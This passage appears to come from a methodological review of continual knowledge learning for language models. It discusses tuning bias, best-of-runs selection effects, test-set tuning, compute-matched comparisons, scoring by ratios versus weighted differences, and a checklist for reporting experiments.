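Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Shi and colleagues tried four weights for the replay penalty in InstructReplay, their method, which replays the original model's answers to general instructions. They acknowledge that they have yet to tune each method separately, so LoRA's small gain on new facts in their experiment may be partly due to a learning rate that was too low.

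### The best of several runs

Öncel and colleagues reported the best run for each model, but they generally tried fewer learning rates on the larger models, which take more compute to train. Their results tables list eleven rates for Gemma 3 1B, four for each of the two smaller Llamas, two each for OLMo2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and only one for OLMo2 7B.

The best of many runs looks better than the best of a few even if the settings make no difference. Suppose all the learning rates are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The best of two runs then lies on average 0.56σ above the true score, the best of four 1.03σ, and the best of eleven 1.59σ.

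Their reruns of two models, which changed the scores on events after the cutoff by +0.015 and −0.012, give a rough idea of σ. Two runs differ by more than either differs from the true score, so the estimate is

σ ≈ √[(0.015² + 0.012²) ÷ 4] ≈ 0.01

Luck could therefore add up to about 0.016 to Gemma's score and nothing to OLMo2 7B's. Averaged over the six models, it would add at most about 0.008, compared with a reported average gain of 0.043. The main finding still holds, especially since the largest gain, 0.09, went to the model with a single try. But there were only two reruns, and the significance test across the six models (p = 0.031) doesn't account for selecting the best run.

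Noise also limits how precisely the sweep can identify the best rate. Gemma's average score was 0.50 or 0.51 at every rate from 2e-5 to 8e-5, so the recommended rate of 3e-5 is one of a broad range of rates that scored about the same.

Shi and colleagues trained InstructReplay and its two strongest competitors three times on each of six combinations of model and subject. One competitor, Self-Rewrite, trains on the original model's rewording of the new answers. For Qwen3 on technical documents, InstructReplay led Self-Rewrite by 1.74 points in the first run, the one shown in the main results table. Self-Rewrite led by 0.23 points in the third run, and InstructReplay's average lead over the three runs was 0.54 points, too small to count as a win. In the other five combinations, InstructReplay beat both competitors in every run.

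Rerunning training doesn't show how much a result depends on the particular test questions. Shi and colleagues estimated this by repeatedly resampling their test questions. For the 1.74-point lead, the interval ran from −5.2 to 8.4 after a correction for the number of comparisons. More test questions would narrow that interval, but more training runs would not.

### Tuning on the test

Choosing the learning rate or any other setting on the final test questions inflates a method's score, just as choosing the stopping point on them does. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, list several influential papers on image classification that tuned directly on test data. They propose tuning on one dataset and testing on another with the same number of tasks and classes. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, each with five orderings of the tasks, and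 used the best combination unchanged on the second dataset.

In over 8,000 experiments by Cha and Cho, many newer methods lost their advantage. In one comparison, they tuned the methods on 100 image categories, where the newer ones generally did better, as their papers had reported. With the same settings on 100 different categories, two leading methods from 2022 and a similar newer one fell behind methods from 2019 and 2020, and one of them sometimes failed to train. The same could happen with news questions, though these experiments don't show which CKL methods are overrated.

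Shi and colleagues tested InstructReplay this way on a small scale. They chose the replay weight on two of their six combinations and used it unchanged on the other four, where InstructReplay beat the strongest competitor by at least 5.16 points.

A developer who updates a model every year faces a harder problem, because next year's news isn't available for tuning. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) compares five tuning methods on sequences of image-classification tasks. The usual method trains on the whole sequence with every setting, which nobody could do in practice. The realistic method that needs the least computation tunes on the first task and keeps those settings. With ten tasks and 30 settings, it takes about 40 single-task training runs instead of 300.

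First-task tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.9 points on average, and no way of tuning was consistently best. Default settings mostly did worse than tuned ones. Some differences were much larger than the average, and on one dataset the tuning procedure changed which of two methods scored higher. With whole-sequence tuning, DER++ scored 51.9% and ESMER 45.1%, but with first-task tuning, DER++ scored 46.1% and ESMER 47.1%.

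For CKL, first-task tuning would mean choosing settings on an early slice of new text and testing on later ones. A developer with a model whose cutoff is December 2023 could tune on news from early 2024 and test on questions from 2025. Lee and colleagues warn that this fails if the first task is a poor guide to the later ones. That could happen over a long series of updates, since Li and colleagues got good results on web crawls by lowering the peak learning rate from one update to the next.

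### Equal epochs, equal steps and equal cost

When replayed text takes up part of each batch, a replay method can't match plain training in both epochs and steps, just as two methods can't when their batch sizes differ. If plain training covers the new text once in 200 steps, a replay method that fills half of each batch with old text needs 400. If both train for one epoch of new text, the replay method gets twice as many weight updates. If both train for 200 steps, it covers only half of the new text.

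Shi and colleagues kept both quantities equal by adding the replayed sequences to each batch instead of replacing new ones, but this made the training compute unequal. On the biomedical articles, InstructReplay took 1.6 to 2.2 GPU-hours per model, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for Self-Rewrite, not counting preparing the training data. A developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours could use the difference to try more settings for Self-Rewrite.

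### Ratios, differences and matched gains

Even with well-chosen settings, the winner can depend on how the researchers combine gains and losses. FUAR divides losses by gains. Shi and colleagues subtract them, with a weight β on forgetting:

score = A − β × F

The table shows three measures calculated from their results for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on biomedical articles. A is the gain on new questions and F is the average decline on five general tests, both in percentage points. The last column uses a smaller weight than the 1 used in their main results.

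| Method | A | F | F ÷ A (lower is better) | A − F | A − 0.25 × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.9 | 43.0 | 2.06 | −22.1 | 10.2 |
| LoRA | 5.7 | 15.6 | 2.75 | −9.9 | 1.8 |
| Self-Rewrite | 15.4 | 27.2 | 1.76 | −11.8 | 8.6 |
| InstructReplay | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.19 | 18.2 | 21.4 |

InstructReplay ranks first on every measure, but the other three methods rank in a different order on each one. LoRA is second on the difference and last on the other two measures. Plain fine-tuning is last on the difference and second on the measure that gives forgetting less weight.

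The weight at which two methods tie is the difference in their gains divided by the difference in their losses. For plain fine-tuning and LoRA it is

β = (20.90 − 5.66) ÷ (42.97 − 15.57) = 0.56

so LoRA wins only if a point of forgetting matters more than about half a point of learning. No experiment can determine the right weight, because it depends on what the developer needs the model for. Researchers can instead report the range of weights for which their conclusion holds. Shi and colleagues found that InstructReplay beat its seven main competitors in all six combinations whenever β was above 0.31.

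A difference can also be compared with the result of not updating the model, which scores zero. In the table, three of the four methods score below zero at a weight of 1, so by that standard the developer would do better to leave the model alone than to update it with any of those three. A ratio can't be used for this comparison, because an unchanged model gives 0 ÷ 0.

Comparing forgetting at the same level of acquisition avoids the weight altogether. For Qwen3 on biomedical articles, Self-Rewrite and InstructReplay both gained exactly 18.75 points, while their losses were 10.31 and 0.17. Methods rarely match so neatly, but researchers can run plain training at several learning rates and interpolate between the results. If two runs gained A₁ and A₂ and lost F₁ and F₂, the expected loss at a gain of a is

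F₁ + (a − A₁) ÷ (A₂ − A₁) × (F₂ − F₁)

In the 2021 learning-rate sweep on T5, K-Adapter gained 6.03 points on new facts and lost 4.24 on old ones at a rate of 1e-4. Plain training gained 4.66 and lost 5.02 at 1e-5, and gained 6.31 and lost 6.72 at 1e-4. Linear interpolation between the two plain-training results gives a loss of 6.43 at K-Adapter's gain, about 2.2 points more than K-Adapter lost. This difference is only slightly larger than the 1.7 points between two K-Adapter runs with the same settings.

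The same model, given plain training and tested on the same questions, is a better baseline for this comparison than the line Öncel and colleagues fitted to results from several models.

### What a comparison should report

- **Steps as well as epochs.** The number and length of the training sequences and the batch size let readers work out the rest.
- **The optimiser and the full schedule.** This includes the warmup, the peak rate, the decay and whether the optimiser's state carried over from earlier training.
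- **The share of new text in each batch.** "32 new sequences and 32 replayed ones" is clearer than "with replay".
- **Every setting tried for every method, including failures.** O'Neill and colleagues excluded 38 of 1,008 planned runs because they did not beat the starting model, and they state that all 38 were LoRA runs at the highest learning rate.
- **Several runs of each method with different random seeds.** Individual scores are more useful than an average alone, since they show whether one lucky run produced the lead.
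- **Probe scores during training.** Loss is a poor substitute, especially when the models differ. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower validation loss went with better task quality among similar runs of one model, but the relationship did not carry over between model families.
- **Separate questions for tuning.** In a CKL study, these should come from a different period than the final test questions.
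- **Gains and losses as separate numbers.** Readers who weigh forgetting differently can then work out their own ranking.
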